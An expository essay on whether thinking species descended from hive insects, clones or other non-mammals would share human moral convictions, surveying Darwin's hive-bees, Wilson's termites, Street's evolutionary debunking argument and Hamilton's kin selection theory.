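# What minds descended from hive, clonal or non-mammalian ancestors might value

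## The question and the biology it needs

Since Charles Darwin, biologists and philosophers have asked how far human morality depends on the kind of animal humans descend from. Human ancestors were mammals that nursed helpless young, combined two parents' genes in each child, and lived in groups where some members outranked others. If the first thinking species on some planet had instead descended from termites, or from animals that clone themselves, which human moral convictions would it share?

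The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists several of these convictions that turn up across times and cultures. People think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that good treatment is a reason to treat someone well in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. Another conviction is especially important for this subject, the belief that how a particular being's life goes matters for its own sake, apart from the being's use to a group. This report calls it concern for individual welfare. Someone who thinks a dying old man still deserves comfort, though he will never do anything for anybody again, has this concern, but a thinking termite might lack it.

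In a private notebook quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin looked at man as a naturalist would look at any other mammal and found "parental, conjugal and social instincts". These three adjectives fit the features at issue fairly well. A mammalian mother feeds her young from her own body, and the young die if nobody looks after them. Sexual reproduction makes every child a new mixture, and it involves mates and all the feelings humans have about them. The social instincts of primates belong to groups whose members know one another, make alliances and compete for rank. Street observes that chimpanzees seem to experience another's help, including support in the group's hierarchy, as a reason to help that individual in return.

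Other animals lack one or more of these features, in different combinations. Many birds pair up and feed their chicks, but not with milk. Octopuses mate, live mostly alone and grow up without parents. Clonal animals reproduce without mating. Termites have a mother and a father, but most members of a mature colony may never breed. The comparisons have to go feature by feature because no living animal is simply the opposite of a human.

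### Hives, castes and clones

A eusocial species, such as the honeybee, lives in colonies where generations overlap, members rear the young jointly, and most members reproduce little or not at all. Biologists have extended the category beyond bees, ants, wasps and termites. *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* lists aphids, thrips, shrimps, beetles and naked mole-rats. Naked mole-rats are mammals and nurse their young, so hive life and mammalian parenting can occur together. *The naked truth*, a review of mole-rat biology, reports that laboratory studies found fewer than 1% of individuals could reproduce. Some biologists still don't call mole-rats eusocial, because they have no specialized castes that form before sexual maturity.

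A caste is a group within a colony that specializes in one role, such as queen, worker or soldier. *Influence of Soldiers on Exploratory Foraging Behavior in the Formosan Subterranean Termite* explains that soldiers of subterranean termites have jaws so altered for fighting that they cannot feed or groom themselves. They survive only because workers look after them. The queen of a fungus-growing termite may lay up to 40,000 eggs a day (Korb 2008, *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?*).

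Korb describes termites as "basically social cockroaches", whereas ants descend from predatory wasps, and the two groups evolved colony life separately. Termite species also differ from one another. In more than three quarters of them, workers and soldiers help to raise the young and have little capacity to breed. But some termites live inside the piece of wood they eat, and their "workers" are immature insects that may become sterile soldiers, grow wings and leave, or stay and inherit the nest. In three drywood species that Korb discusses, these "false workers" do not tend eggs or young. A thinking descendant of drywood termites might therefore start with instincts closer to those of grown children waiting to inherit the family house than to those of a devoted nurse.

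The same variety affects the term superorganism, which means a colony so integrated that its members relate to it roughly as cells relate to a body. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler introduced the idea, and *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes his comparison of the queen to an egg and the castes to an animal's tissues. Later biologists have tightened this into a threshold. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* summarizes Jacobus Boomsma's view that a colony becomes a superorganism when its workers' bodies commit them irreversibly to the worker's role. Ants and honeybees are the standard examples. Whether the term fits termites is disputed. In *A new narrative for social immunity research in termites*, Goes, Cole and colleagues (2026) sort termite species by a worker's chance of ever breeding, which is real in some lineages, remote in others,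 and absent in the rest. They predict that workers with no chance will take on tasks for the colony unconditionally, even to their own detriment, while workers with some chance will hold back. The published observations are still too patchy to test that prediction properly.

A clonal organism reproduces without mixing genes from two parents, so its offspring are near-copies of it. Aphids do this in summer, when females bear daughters without mating. Sexual reproduction is less efficient, because a sexual population puts about half its reproductive resources into males, which often contribute little to the young. Aanen (2018) sets out this argument in *The disposable male* and adds that it fits termites less well, since termite males usually do their share of the colony's work. Yet Yashiro, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *Loss of males from mixed-sex societies in termites*, found all-female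 termite colonies that reproduce asexually. A lineage can therefore live in hives and reproduce without sex, although its offspring may not be exact copies, because in some asexual species the mother's own two sets of genes are reshuffled as the egg forms.

Evolutionary biologists distinguish siblings from clones by their relatedness, written *r*, which measures how much likelier two individuals are to share a gene by descent than random members of the population. Jonathan Birch stresses the comparison with random members, which is easy to miss, in *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas*. Any two humans share nearly all their DNA, yet two strangers have an *r* of about zero because they are no more genetically alike than a random pair.

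Full siblings have a relatedness, *r*, of 1/2. A girl inherits a given gene from one of her parents, that parent carries two versions, and her brother has a one-half chance of receiving the same version. Relatedness is also 1/2 between parent and child, 1/4 between grandparent and grandchild, 1/8 between first cousins, and 1 between clones. Some of these values differ in ants, bees and wasps, because their males hatch from unfertilized eggs and have a single set of chromosomes, an arrangement called haplodiploidy. A father therefore gives every daughter exactly the same genes. Relatedness between full sisters is 3/4, while a sister's relatedness to her brother is only 1/4.

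Termites are different. When one unrelated pair founds a colony, Korb puts the relatedness of full siblings at 1/2, the same as in a human family. This weakens the explanation that a hive's members cooperate because they are practically one individual. *Multicellularity in animals* makes a similar point against comparing a colony to a body, because an animal's cells are usually clones, while the members of an insect colony usually are not. Relatedness matters because of Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping when relatedness (*r*) times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper.

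### What a behaviour is for and what an animal wants

A father gets out of bed at three in the morning because his baby is crying. An evolutionary biologist would explain that parents who responded to crying infants left more surviving descendants than parents who slept on. That explains how the behaviour evolved, but the father's own motive is different. He wants the baby to be all right. He isn't thinking about genes, and he would get up for an adopted child too.

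The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* distinguishes two sorts of altruism. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers an organism's own expected number of offspring and raises another's, whatever the organism thinks or intends. Psychological altruism is acting with the intention of helping. Either can occur without the other. A kind act may leave everyone's number of offspring unchanged, and a selfish one may greatly raise somebody else's. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that selection may well have produced psychological altruism, because if good care of children leads to more descendants, parents who truly care should do better than parents who only pretend to.

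For this reason, a thinking termite would not have to be a cold calculator of genetic advantage, any more than the father has to be. Nor does the fact that ants die for their colonies show that they are already generous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ants and termites presumably have no conscious intentions, so it makes little sense to call them generous or selfish.

Several motives can also serve the same evolutionary function, and the differences between them bear directly on individual welfare. A thinking worker might feed a larva because she feels tenderness for it, because she is devoted to the colony and regards the larva as part of it, or because the smell of hungry brood bothers her until she deals with it. The larva gets fed in each case, so selection would do little to favour one motive over the others, but only the tender worker cares about the larva for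 its own sake. Knowing what selection favoured in a lineage therefore narrows the range of possible values but does not settle which of them the lineage would have.

### The continuity assumption

Any argument from the behaviour of ants to the morals of a thinking species needs an assumption that connects behaviour to values. Nearly everyone who has written on the subject relies, openly or not, on the continuity assumption, which is that what a thinking species values will loosely follow what its ancestors were selected to want.

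Street gives the clearest version, while arguing about whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. She starts from what she calls a basic evaluative tendency, an unreflective pull to experience something as called for. A bird that feels drawn to feed its chicks has a primitive one. Such pulls are plausibly heritable, so selection can act on them. The ability to put a judgement into words, step back from it and question it came much later and built on them. She concludes that if our ancestors' basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been very different too, "in loosely corresponding ways".

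The word "loosely" is important, because Street grants that culture can carry judgements a long way from the underlying tendencies, and that people can notice a tendency in themselves and decide to fight it. The main dispute is over how far judgements can depart from these tendencies, and critics challenged Darwin on this point as soon as he applied the same kind of reasoning to hive-bees.

The assumption that a species' instincts would shape the values of its thinking descendants is also weaker for insects than for apes, though still reasonable. A chimpanzee very likely feels something that its thinking descendants could go on feeling. If an ant follows rules without feeling any pull to do so, its descendants would have to evolve feelings along with intelligence, and the example of the worker with the larva shows that more than one set of feelings could fit the same behaviour. The relevant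 ancestors are also the last ones before reflection began, and a lineage's way of life might change a great deal before then, changing its instincts too. Without the assumption, we could not use studies of ant colonies to infer what ants' thinking descendants might value.

### Who does the thinking in a hive

"Intelligent hive" can mean at least three things, and arguments about hive morality often slide between them.

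Each worker in a colony might be able to think. The entomologist Edward O. Wilson imagined civilized termites of this kind in *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), with ten-kilogram bodies and larger brains. Individual welfare here means what it means among humans, because every member of the colony has a point of view. The question is whether members care how one another's lives go, or only how the colony fares.

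Or only the queen might think, served by workers no brighter than today's ants. She would regard a worker much as a farmer regards a cow if workers can feel, or as a person regards a fingernail if they can't. The only minds like hers would be other queens, most of them her rivals. Such a species could have a rich morality among queens that excludes workers.

The last possibility is that the colony thinks as a whole. Noema's *One Day Robots May Be As Smart As Ants* quotes the ecologist Rob Dunn, who holds that single ants follow fixed rules and are not inventive, but that creative behaviour emerges from the rules collectively. Whether that process could ever amount to a mind is a separate question. If it could, the workers would be something like neurons, and the colony would be the individual whose welfare was in question. The colony might care little about losing a thousand workers and still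 be very scrupulous in how it treated neighbouring colonies.

An estimate of whether a hive species would "care about individuals" has no definite meaning until it specifies who the individuals are. For example, a hive might throw its injured out to die. If every worker thinks, the hive is abandoning a fellow. If only the queen thinks, the same act is closer to how people treat livestock. If the colony thinks as a whole, the act may be nothing more than hygiene, unless single workers can suffer. In that case a human visitor would have grounds to object, though the colony might find the objection hard to understand.

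### Evidence from a single case

Humans are the only technological species anyone has observed, and there might not be a second even if life on other planets is common. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus argues from the evolution of cognition on Earth that aliens may be good at solving problems, using tools and learning without having the human kind of intelligence.

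The evidence is therefore indirect, and different kinds bear on different steps of the argument. Thought experiments can show which conclusions follow from the continuity assumption, but not that the assumption is true. Kinship theory predicts whom an evolved creature should help, but not what helping feels like. Experiments on mammals, birds, fish and octopuses test motives more directly, since researchers can block a hormone or offer an animal a choice. Studies of humans and other primates test whether moral attitudes vary with mating and rank. Observations of colonies and clones record what such animals do to one another, but none of these animals is a thinking being we could ask about its values. The remaining evidence consists of arguments about which lineages could build a civilization at all, and estimates by people who write about the long-term future, which are mostly educated guesses.

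Humans are the only thinking species we can study, which makes it hard to tell which of their values depend on mammalian ancestry. Humans nurse their young and think that each person matters. Nursing may explain that conviction, or any creatures clever enough to bargain with one another might arrive at it, however they raised their young. Separating the two explanations would require comparing many thinking species, some with mammal-like ancestors and some without. Wilson also took seriously the possibility that high intelligence requires a mammalian kind of society, in which case only one sort of thinking species could ever exist. He very much doubted this, but had no second civilization to offer as evidence.

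## Thought experiments from Darwin's bees to Street's social insects

### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He added that this conscience need not match ours, because he expected right and wrong to vary between species, just as many animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things. As an extreme case, he wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

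Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill daughters who would become queens themselves. Darwin supposed that selection had favoured such hatred between close relatives because it served the community. He used his theory of how a conscience forms to explain how the killing could become a duty. He thought that the social instincts grew out of affection between parents and young, and that they are always at work in a social animal, while a desire such as hunger is strong for a short time and then hard to recall. An animal with a good memory that has failed its companions for a meal will remember this once its hunger has gone, while its social instinct remains unsatisfied. Darwin thought remorse came from that dissatisfaction. Language then lets the community tell each member what it expects, and habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community.

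The lasting instinct in this account need not be gentle. A thinking bee who had spared a brother would later feel that she ought to have killed him.

The example is less precise than it looks because, as the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer observes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Darwin did not separate a creature's circumstances from its make-up. Human babies in a beehive would still be human, so the example works only if people had evolved as bees did. The brothers are also a difficulty, because if the whole species can think, they would surely think of interfering.

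Darwin also left open what the sisters feel when they kill their brothers. In his theory, a conscience exists because impulses conflict, and a sister might have to overcome fondness for her brother. People have sent sons to war out of duty and mourned them for the rest of their lives. Darwin's bees could likewise care about individual welfare and still kill because another value was stronger.

### Cobbe's objection and Sidgwick's milder bee

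Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish-born philosopher who campaigned for women's rights and later against experiments on live animals, attacked the example in the same year. She held that a moral law needs a divine lawgiver. According to Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*, Darwin had eagerly sought her review of the book, and the two fell out over it. Cobbe argued that Darwin had reduced conscience to a "provincial prejudice" of one little world, which better-informed people on Mars would smile at. She thought the bee example turned social duty upside down. She also thought that what is right differs from what is useful to a species, and that a theory that equated the two could admit any cruelty into its moral code.

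Darwin first answered Cobbe privately, through his wife, in an April 1871 letter, *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*. He suggested that even in the thinking hive-bee, the principle of acting for the good of others in the community would still rule. Three years later, in the second edition of *The Descent of Man*, he replied publicly that Cobbe had overlooked the fact that the bee's instincts arose for the good of the community.

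Cobbe thought Darwin's bees reversed morality, but Darwin thought the same principle simply produced different duties. He had a point, since his bees are not selfish. But the principle doesn't protect the drones, even though they also belong to the community. It allows a morality to be thoroughly altruistic and still permit killing any member whose death helps the rest. Darwin's standard for the general good, which Lillehammer quotes, was the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health. That standard counts individuals only toward a total, and a hive might reach a higher total without its drones.

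The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, reviewing Cobbe's essays in the *Academy* in 1872, was more hopeful. He felt sure that a superior bee would aspire to "a milder solution" of the population question (how many bees the hive should feed). The remark Darwin quoted does not describe that solution, but an obvious candidate would be to rear fewer brothers.

Darwin doubted it. He wrote that many or most of the peoples he called savages dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, by letting several men share a wife, or by promiscuity. If this is accurate, it is fair evidence against the idea that intelligence quickly makes a species mild, because those people could reflect as well as Sidgwick could. It is weaker evidence about where reflection leads in the long run, since many societies have come to condemn infanticide. Darwin probably condemned it too. But Lillehammer points out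 that Darwin's answer to Cobbe obliged him to approve of infanticide unless he could show that it had not served those communities, and it is far from clear that he would have approved.

The historian Greg Priest describes another exchange over the bees. Francis Ellingwood Abbot, a Unitarian minister in Boston, liked Darwin's natural history of conscience but insisted in 1874 that all moral beings would converge on the same principles. Darwin replied that he could not see why. He argued that social animals are instinctively obliged not to kill one another habitually, and mothers to protect their offspring, because the species could not otherwise live in society. But the obligations would differ "to a certain extent" between species, and he saw no reason for this to change once an animal could judge its own conduct. Years later Darwin's sons asked the philosopher William James what he thought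 of the letters. James sided with Darwin, and in his reading no single standard could measure a rabbit's virtue against a lion's.

The two obligations in the letter are about the closest Darwin came to naming moral rules that any social species would share. The bees in his own example fit them badly, because the workers kill their brothers every year and the queen attacks some of her daughters. At most, the bees would share a rule against killing so many members that the society collapses.

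### Wilson's termites

Wilson began his 1979 lecture in the voice of a termite scholar, a descendant of today's fungus-growing termites, speaking to other termites. These termites write in scents, and their universities teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities". They regard their moral imperatives as mostly self-evident and universal.

The termites' imperatives include a love of darkness and of the deep, fungus-filled soil. They take infinite pleasure in songs made of scent and find beauty in eating from a nestmate's anus after moulting. Colony life is central to everything, and there is plenty of war and trade with other colonies. The termites hold the caste system sacred and consider it evil for a worker to reproduce. They feel a deep and mysterious love for the siblings who will breed, which turns to hatred the instant those siblings mate. They reject personal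 rights as an evil. They also delight in cannibalism and believe that "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat", so a sick or injured termite gladly gives up its body as food.

Some of these items matter more than others for individual welfare. A species could love darkness and be as kind as any human. Even the cannibalism may be considerate if a dying termite truly longs for its nestmates to eat it, just as it is considerate to honour a dying person's wishes. The rejection of rights is more troubling, because a termite who did *not* want to be eaten would have no accepted ground for refusing. Wilson does not say what the others would do with it.

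He told the story to illustrate the general claim that human nature and human morality occupy "only a tiny section" of the space of possible social and moral conditions. Human societies look endlessly varied from close up. Wilson compared sociologists to local naturalists immersed in detail, while anthropologists take a wider view and zoologists the widest, with tens of thousands of social species in view. At that scale, the differences among human societies look small.

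That comparison is convincing about social arrangements but less convincing about moralities, because as far as anyone knows only one of those tens of thousands of species has a morality. To argue that species with other social arrangements could have moral systems too, Wilson needs the continuity assumption. He also needs to assume that animals with very different societies could be highly intelligent.

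Wilson also said that "the genes hold culture on a leash," meaning that they limit how far a civilized species can move away from its inherited dispositions. The leash is short for eating, facial expressions and the inclination towards sex, and long for dress, ritual and art. He argued that if a culture adopts a custom that leads to self-destruction or celibacy, any inherited tendency to resist it will spread, because the people who resist leave more descendants.

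This pull may be slow. Wilson estimates that moderate selection can replace one gene with another in as few as ten generations, or two to three hundred years in humans, but that complex new behaviour takes hundreds or thousands of generations. Customs can change many times in that period. His example also comes from a mammal. In a termite colony whose workers never breed, a cult of celibacy among the workers would not reduce the number of young. The risk would come from a custom that encouraged workers to neglect the brood. A termite movement for the care of the sick might last indefinitely if nursing took little food or labour, but it would be unlikely to last if colonies that ate their sick raised many more young.

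### Andromeda and the rules about sex

In *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (1985) posed the problem in terms of a single rule about sex. Ruse and Wilson (1986) gave a general answer in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*. They argued that moral premises are likely to differ between intelligent species because they arise from what they called epigenetic rules, which are inherited biases in development that incline a person towards some choices and away from others.

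Ruse and Wilson's main moral example is the avoidance of incest between brothers and sisters. Children of such unions more often inherit two copies of the same defective gene, and more of them die or fall ill. Most people who avoid incest have never heard of this. Ruse and Wilson attribute their avoidance to a sensitive period that lasts from birth to about the age of six. Children who live closely together during those years seldom form strong sexual bonds later, and the taboo puts this feeling into words. The effect holds even when the children are unrelated and their elders want them to marry, as happened with some children in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese households that raised a son's future bride alongside him.

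The evolved human taboo against incest presupposes mating, a cost to mating with relatives, and a childhood spent with brothers and sisters, so a clonal species would have no use for it. Ruse and Wilson imagined aliens who thought it highly moral to practise incest, cannibalism and parricide, to love darkness and decay, and to eat one another's faeces. They concluded that nobody can translate the ethical code of one species into that of another.

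By similar reasoning, a rule against rape has two parts. The part about sex would mean little to an all-female species that bears daughters without mating. The part about forcing someone against their will could apply wherever creatures have wishes that others can override. Whether the Andromedans would accept this second part depends on whether they care about one another's wishes, which has no obvious connection with how they reproduce.

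Ruse and Wilson also give a reason to doubt their own conclusion about translation. They remark that the emphasis some philosophers place on fairness and justice looks like a product of reciprocal altruism, in which an animal helps another and can expect help in return. Because reciprocal altruism can work between non-relatives, any intelligent species whose members or colonies exchange favours over a long time would have a use for fairness, whatever its family life was like. Wilson's termites trade with other colonies, so they might have strict rules about dealing honestly with them but none that protect a sick worker at home.

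Thirty years after the Andromeda essay, Ruse (2015) still held the general view, in *Klaatu Barada Nikto*, that alien morality could be very different from ours.

### Street's lions, bonobos and insects

Street imagines humans having evolved more like three other kinds of animal. If they had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation demanded killing offspring that were not their own. Females would have no strong tendency to hold the killing against them and would soon accept the killers as mates. If humans had evolved more like bonobos, they would feel that sex was called for with all kinds of partners in all kinds of circumstances. If they had evolved more like social insects, they would feel an overwhelming pull to devote themselves to the whole community and only the weakest pull to look after themselves, and they would regard their own survival as good only so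 far as it was useful to the community.

The continuity assumption implies that the reflective judgements of such creatures would match these inclinations, but only loosely, so lions capable of reflection would not necessarily all favour infanticide.

The first two cases are useful because lions and bonobos are mammals. Lionesses nurse their cubs, but Street can describe a lion morality that tolerates killing cubs. If the description is plausible, nursing by itself is not enough to make a species believe that every infant matters. It may only make mothers strongly attached to their own infants.

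The insect case is ambiguous. Street describes creatures who care little about their *own* survival, which differs from caring little about individuals. A nurse who risks her life in an epidemic may place a low value on her own survival because each patient matters to her. "The welfare of the entire community" might mean the welfare of every member, which would make the creatures saintly, or the size and strength of the colony, which would make them like Darwin's bees. Street's argument works with either reading, so she didn't need to choose.

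Her paper also differs from Darwin on one detail. Among the judgements that Street says selection should have eliminated is that being kin to someone is a reason to harm them. Darwin's workers seem to make nearly that judgement about their brothers. Street and Darwin can both be right, because she is describing what would be disastrous for creatures that reproduce as humans do, and harming a relative may be advantageous in a hive where others do the breeding. So nobody can infer a hive's family values from the general principle that evolved creatures favour their kin.

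### Would reflection undo a hive morality?

Sidgwick based his view of the superior bee on his belief that a clear thinker could see certain moral principles to be true, as one sees the truth of an axiom in geometry. Lillehammer sets out the three principles that Sidgwick proposed in *The Methods of Ethics*: one ought to aim at one's own good; the good of one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other; and general rules should apply impartially.

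The second principle would help the drones most. A worker who accepted it could no longer treat her brother's death as if it didn't matter, and would have a reason to look for a way to run the hive without it. The philosopher Peter Singer later defended this approach. He argued that reason evolved, but that a creature that can reason can follow an argument whether or not the conclusion helps spread its genes.

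Lillehammer doubts that the principles can do so much, and his doubts apply well to hives. The principles are very general. Giving equal weight to everyone's good leaves open what a bee's good consists of, and it would allow the workers to kill the drones if that saved a larger number of sisters from starving. The principles can also conflict. Sidgwick never managed to reconcile a person's own good with the general good, and he thought that where they clashed, non-rational impulses would have to decide, which in a hive would mean a hive's impulses.

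Lillehammer's last worry is that the axioms may not be as independent of human nature as they look. On one interpretation of Sidgwick, they state what reason requires under the basic conditions of *human* life. Under other conditions, other principles might seem self-evident. A worker with hardly any interest in her own survival might be puzzled to hear that she ought to aim at her own good. A colony that thinks as a single mind could accept that every individual counts equally, but take "individual" to mean a whole colony.

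Street thinks Sidgwick's picture of reflection is wrong from the start, because a person can examine one value only by holding others fixed and judging by those. She can examine the others in turn, but she can't set all her values aside at once and still judge. A hive species that began with hive values would therefore reflect by testing some of those values against the rest. Wilson made much the same point in 1979, when he said that we have to choose among our inborn motives using guides that are themselves inborn motives. The termites he imagined have a long tradition of moral philosophy, which has produced an exact statement of the feelings termites began with.

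But testing values against one another can change a morality greatly. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, the philosopher Knut Olav Skarsaune points out that people have rejected three inherited tendencies that Street mentions. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche and some of his followers rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject treating outsiders worse than members of their own group. These examples show what people profess, not necessarily how they behave. Still, a hive species might come to disown killing drones, just as many humans have come to disown revenge.

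Skarsaune thinks that pleasure and pain have a stronger influence on what we believe. People can't help believing that it is bad to starve or to have their limbs broken. If that is true of any creature that feels pain, thinking termites would share at least one conviction with us, that pain is usually bad for whoever suffers it. Skarsaune distinguishes this from the claim that everyone has a reason to prevent the pain, which doesn't follow from it. A termite could be sure that its own broken leg was a bad thing and still see no reason to care about anyone else's.

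How far reflection would change a species' values therefore depends on the motives it starts with. Suppose the thinking workers feel tenderness for larvae and also feel bound to kill drones. One of them might ask why a brother she nursed as a larva a few weeks ago no longer has any claim on her. Using only hive values, she might well arrive at Sidgwick's milder solution. Now suppose the workers feed larvae only because the smell of hungry brood bothers them. They would have no tenderness to extend to drones, and a worker could reflect all her life without finding anything inconsistent in the killing. Street's account of reflection covers both hives. For the second hive to become milder in the way Sidgwick expected, reason alone would have to supply the missing concern, and I know of no demonstration that it can.

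### Would they be making moral judgements at all?

Unlike everyone discussed so far, the philosopher Erik Wielenberg doubts that some of Street's imagined creatures would have a morality at all. *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarizes his reasoning. Human children take a very long time to grow up, so they need parents who stay together and care from other individuals as well. Wielenberg thinks that this long childhood shaped the human moral sense. A species that makes moral judgements as we do may therefore need an evolutionary history quite unlike that of lions or bonobos. He adds that social insects are so different from us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature even permit Street's third case.

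His conditions don't all count against hives. Worker bees provide alloparental care, and in that respect a hive is closer to a human family than a pride of lions is. Hives lack the long childhood, since insects hatch with most of what they need to know, but a thinking insect would presumably have to learn a great deal from its elders. By the time such a lineage could reason about right and wrong, its young might depend on teachers for years, and the adults might have acquired feelings about particular young that no living ant has. This possibility makes a moral hive species easier to believe in, but it also makes the species' morality harder to predict from the behaviour of ants.

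The historian of science Robert Richards makes a more sweeping objection in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019). He accepts that the human moral capacity evolved, much as Darwin said, but denies that we can coherently conceive of an alien morality fundamentally different from ours. He attributes the opposing view to Ruse and Wilson.

Much depends on the word "fundamentally". Darwin told Cobbe that his bees would still act for the good of others in their community. If that principle is the foundation of morality, the bees share it with us and differ only in the rules they derive from it, so Richards could accept the whole example. If the foundation includes the belief that each member matters for its own sake, the bees may well lack that belief, and Richards would have to say that what they have is not a morality. The bees would treat their drones the same way under either definition.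 To show that a hive species might not care about individual welfare, it is enough that creatures without that concern could live by strict shared rules and feel guilt when they broke them.

### From conceivable to likely

In *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, the chemist Alfred Kracher (2006) considers when an imaginary alien can teach us anything about morality. He identifies two ways in which imagination fails. Some things are possible that we have not imagined and perhaps cannot, and we easily imagine things that are impossible. He illustrates the second failure with a story from the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor shows a saddler his highly original design for a saddle. The saddler replies that he would have just as much imagination if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather.

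Kracher's remedy is detail, and he cites the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that her colleagues like to announce that they can imagine a certain tribe without actually imagining it. Darwin's bees and Street's insects get one sentence each, but Wilson's termites get two paragraphs, which is enough to start asking practical questions. His termites have scholars who disagree bitterly about whether termite nature is inherited. Scholars take years to train, so colonies that nursed a scholar with a broken leg might do better than colonies that ate it. Scholarly disagreement also requires that members can contradict their nestmates and survive, which is at least the beginning of a personal right. This suggests that a civilized hive would treat its members more carefully than the speech implies, because intelligence makes them hard to replace, though that is not the same as caring about a termite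 apart from its use.

Thought experiments like these can show that a different morality is conceivable. Darwin and his successors described thinking creatures that have consciences, duties and guilt but follow rules that would appal most humans. Of the writers discussed here, only Richards argues that these descriptions contain a contradiction. This is a good reason not to assume that all intelligent creatures would have human values.

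The same examples cannot show that such a morality is likely. Ruse and Wilson write that it is "easy to conceive" of aliens who approve of parricide, but it is just as easy to conceive of thinking bees who have persuaded one another to raise fewer brothers. To judge which is more likely, we would need evidence about which feelings selection produces in hive animals and which of those feelings survive the evolution of intelligence.

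## Kinship theory: whom an evolved creature should care about

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, so it is hard to see how worker bees that leave none could have evolved. In 1964 the English biologist William Hamilton explained this with a theory that also predicts whom an evolved creature should help and how much it should give up to do so. The theory doesn't depend on nursing, marriage or rank, so it applies to termites and clones as well as to people.

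### Counting copies of a gene

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) treated helping relatives as a way for a gene to spread through bodies other than its carrier's. Suppose a rare gene makes its carrier give up *c* offspring so that a full sibling can have *b* more. Each lost offspring would have had a one-half chance of carrying the gene, so the gene loses *c*/2 copies on average. The sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the gene and, if it does, a one-half chance of passing it to each extra child, so the gene gains *b*/4 copies on average. The gene spreads if *b*/4 is greater than *c*/2, which means the sibling must gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, gives the same threshold for full siblings, whose relatedness *r* is 1/2.

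The comparison with random members of the population matters once the gene is common, because helping carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers doesn't change the share of carriers.

If a woman gives up one child and her brother has three more as a result, the rule favours the help, because half of three is more than one. It does not favour the same help to a half-brother (*r* = 1/4) or a first cousin (*r* = 1/8). Hamilton imagined organisms whose genes strictly determined their behaviour, and wrote that among them "no one is prepared to sacrifice his life for any single person", but that each would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

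The rule also permits a good deal of selfishness. Hamilton calculated that siblings should take food or other necessities from each other whenever the taker can use at least half of what the other loses, and that half-siblings should do so whenever the taker can use at least a quarter.

Hamilton saw nothing genetically special about parents and children, apart from the closeness of the tie and a certain asymmetry. Full siblings are just as closely related. By this account, a mammalian mother's devotion comes from the other two terms in Hamilton's rule, the benefit to the recipient and the cost to the helper. A newborn needs her milk to survive, while a grown brother usually gains much less from anything she can give him. A species that reproduces as humans do but doesn't nurse its young would have the same degrees of relatedness within families, but different opportunities to help.

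### Why three-quarters does not explain the hive

In a companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton applied the theory to haplodiploid insects. Full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4. They inherit the same genes from their father, which contributes 1/2, and share half the genes they inherit from their mother, which contributes 1/4. A sister's relatedness to her brother is only 1/4, because he has no father and they share genes only through their mother.

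When an animal helps by rearing siblings in place of its own young, the simplest method is to count the young and weight them by relatedness. Natural selection favours helping when *b* × *r*(siblings) exceeds *c* × *r*(offspring), where *b* is the number of siblings gained and *c* the number of offspring given up. A bee's relatedness is 3/4 to a full sister and 1/2 to a daughter, so rearing two sisters spreads her genes as much as rearing three daughters. Hamilton concluded that even a young female with an empty nest ready for use would do better, other things being equal, to return and help her mother produce another sister. He thought this might be why social life had arisen several times among ants, bees and wasps.

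But a colony must also produce males. A worker who rears as many brothers as sisters has an average relatedness of 1/2 to them, as *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* points out, which is the same as her relatedness to her own sons and daughters. She could rear mostly sisters, but if workers everywhere reared three sisters for every brother, each male would have three mates on average and leave three times as many offspring as a female. A brother, with a relatedness of 1/4, would then be worth as much to her as a sister, with a relatedness of 3/4. But her own sons would also be worth three times as much, so she would gain nothing by rearing siblings instead of her own offspring.

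Some biologists still think haplodiploidy helped hive life evolve. *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera* defends the idea by counting copies of a gene for altruism through the yearly life cycles of wasps and bees. Haplodiploidy cannot be necessary, because termites evolved hive life with ordinary sex determination. Hamilton noted that termites of both sexes are as closely related to their siblings as to their potential offspring, and that both sexes work, as his theory predicts.

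So a thinking bee's ancestry would give her no general reason to be more devoted to her family than a human is. But she might inherit a bias towards sisters over brothers if her ancestors could tell the two apart and their mothers mated only once.

### One mother and one father for life

The leading alternative explanation starts with lifetime monogamy. If a mother has only one mate in her life, all her young are full siblings, and a daughter who stays at home rears young who are as closely related to her, on average, as her own would be. The two relatednesses cancel, and Hamilton's rule becomes *b* > *c*. Helping will then spread if, over many generations, a female can rear even slightly more young at her mother's nest than she could alone. If two males father equal shares of the brood, the average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and a helper has to rear more than four siblings for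 every three offspring she gives up.

Termites meet the condition because the king stays with the queen. An ant or bee father usually dies young, but the queen stores his sperm and does not mate again after founding her colony, so he can keep fathering her offspring for years after his death.

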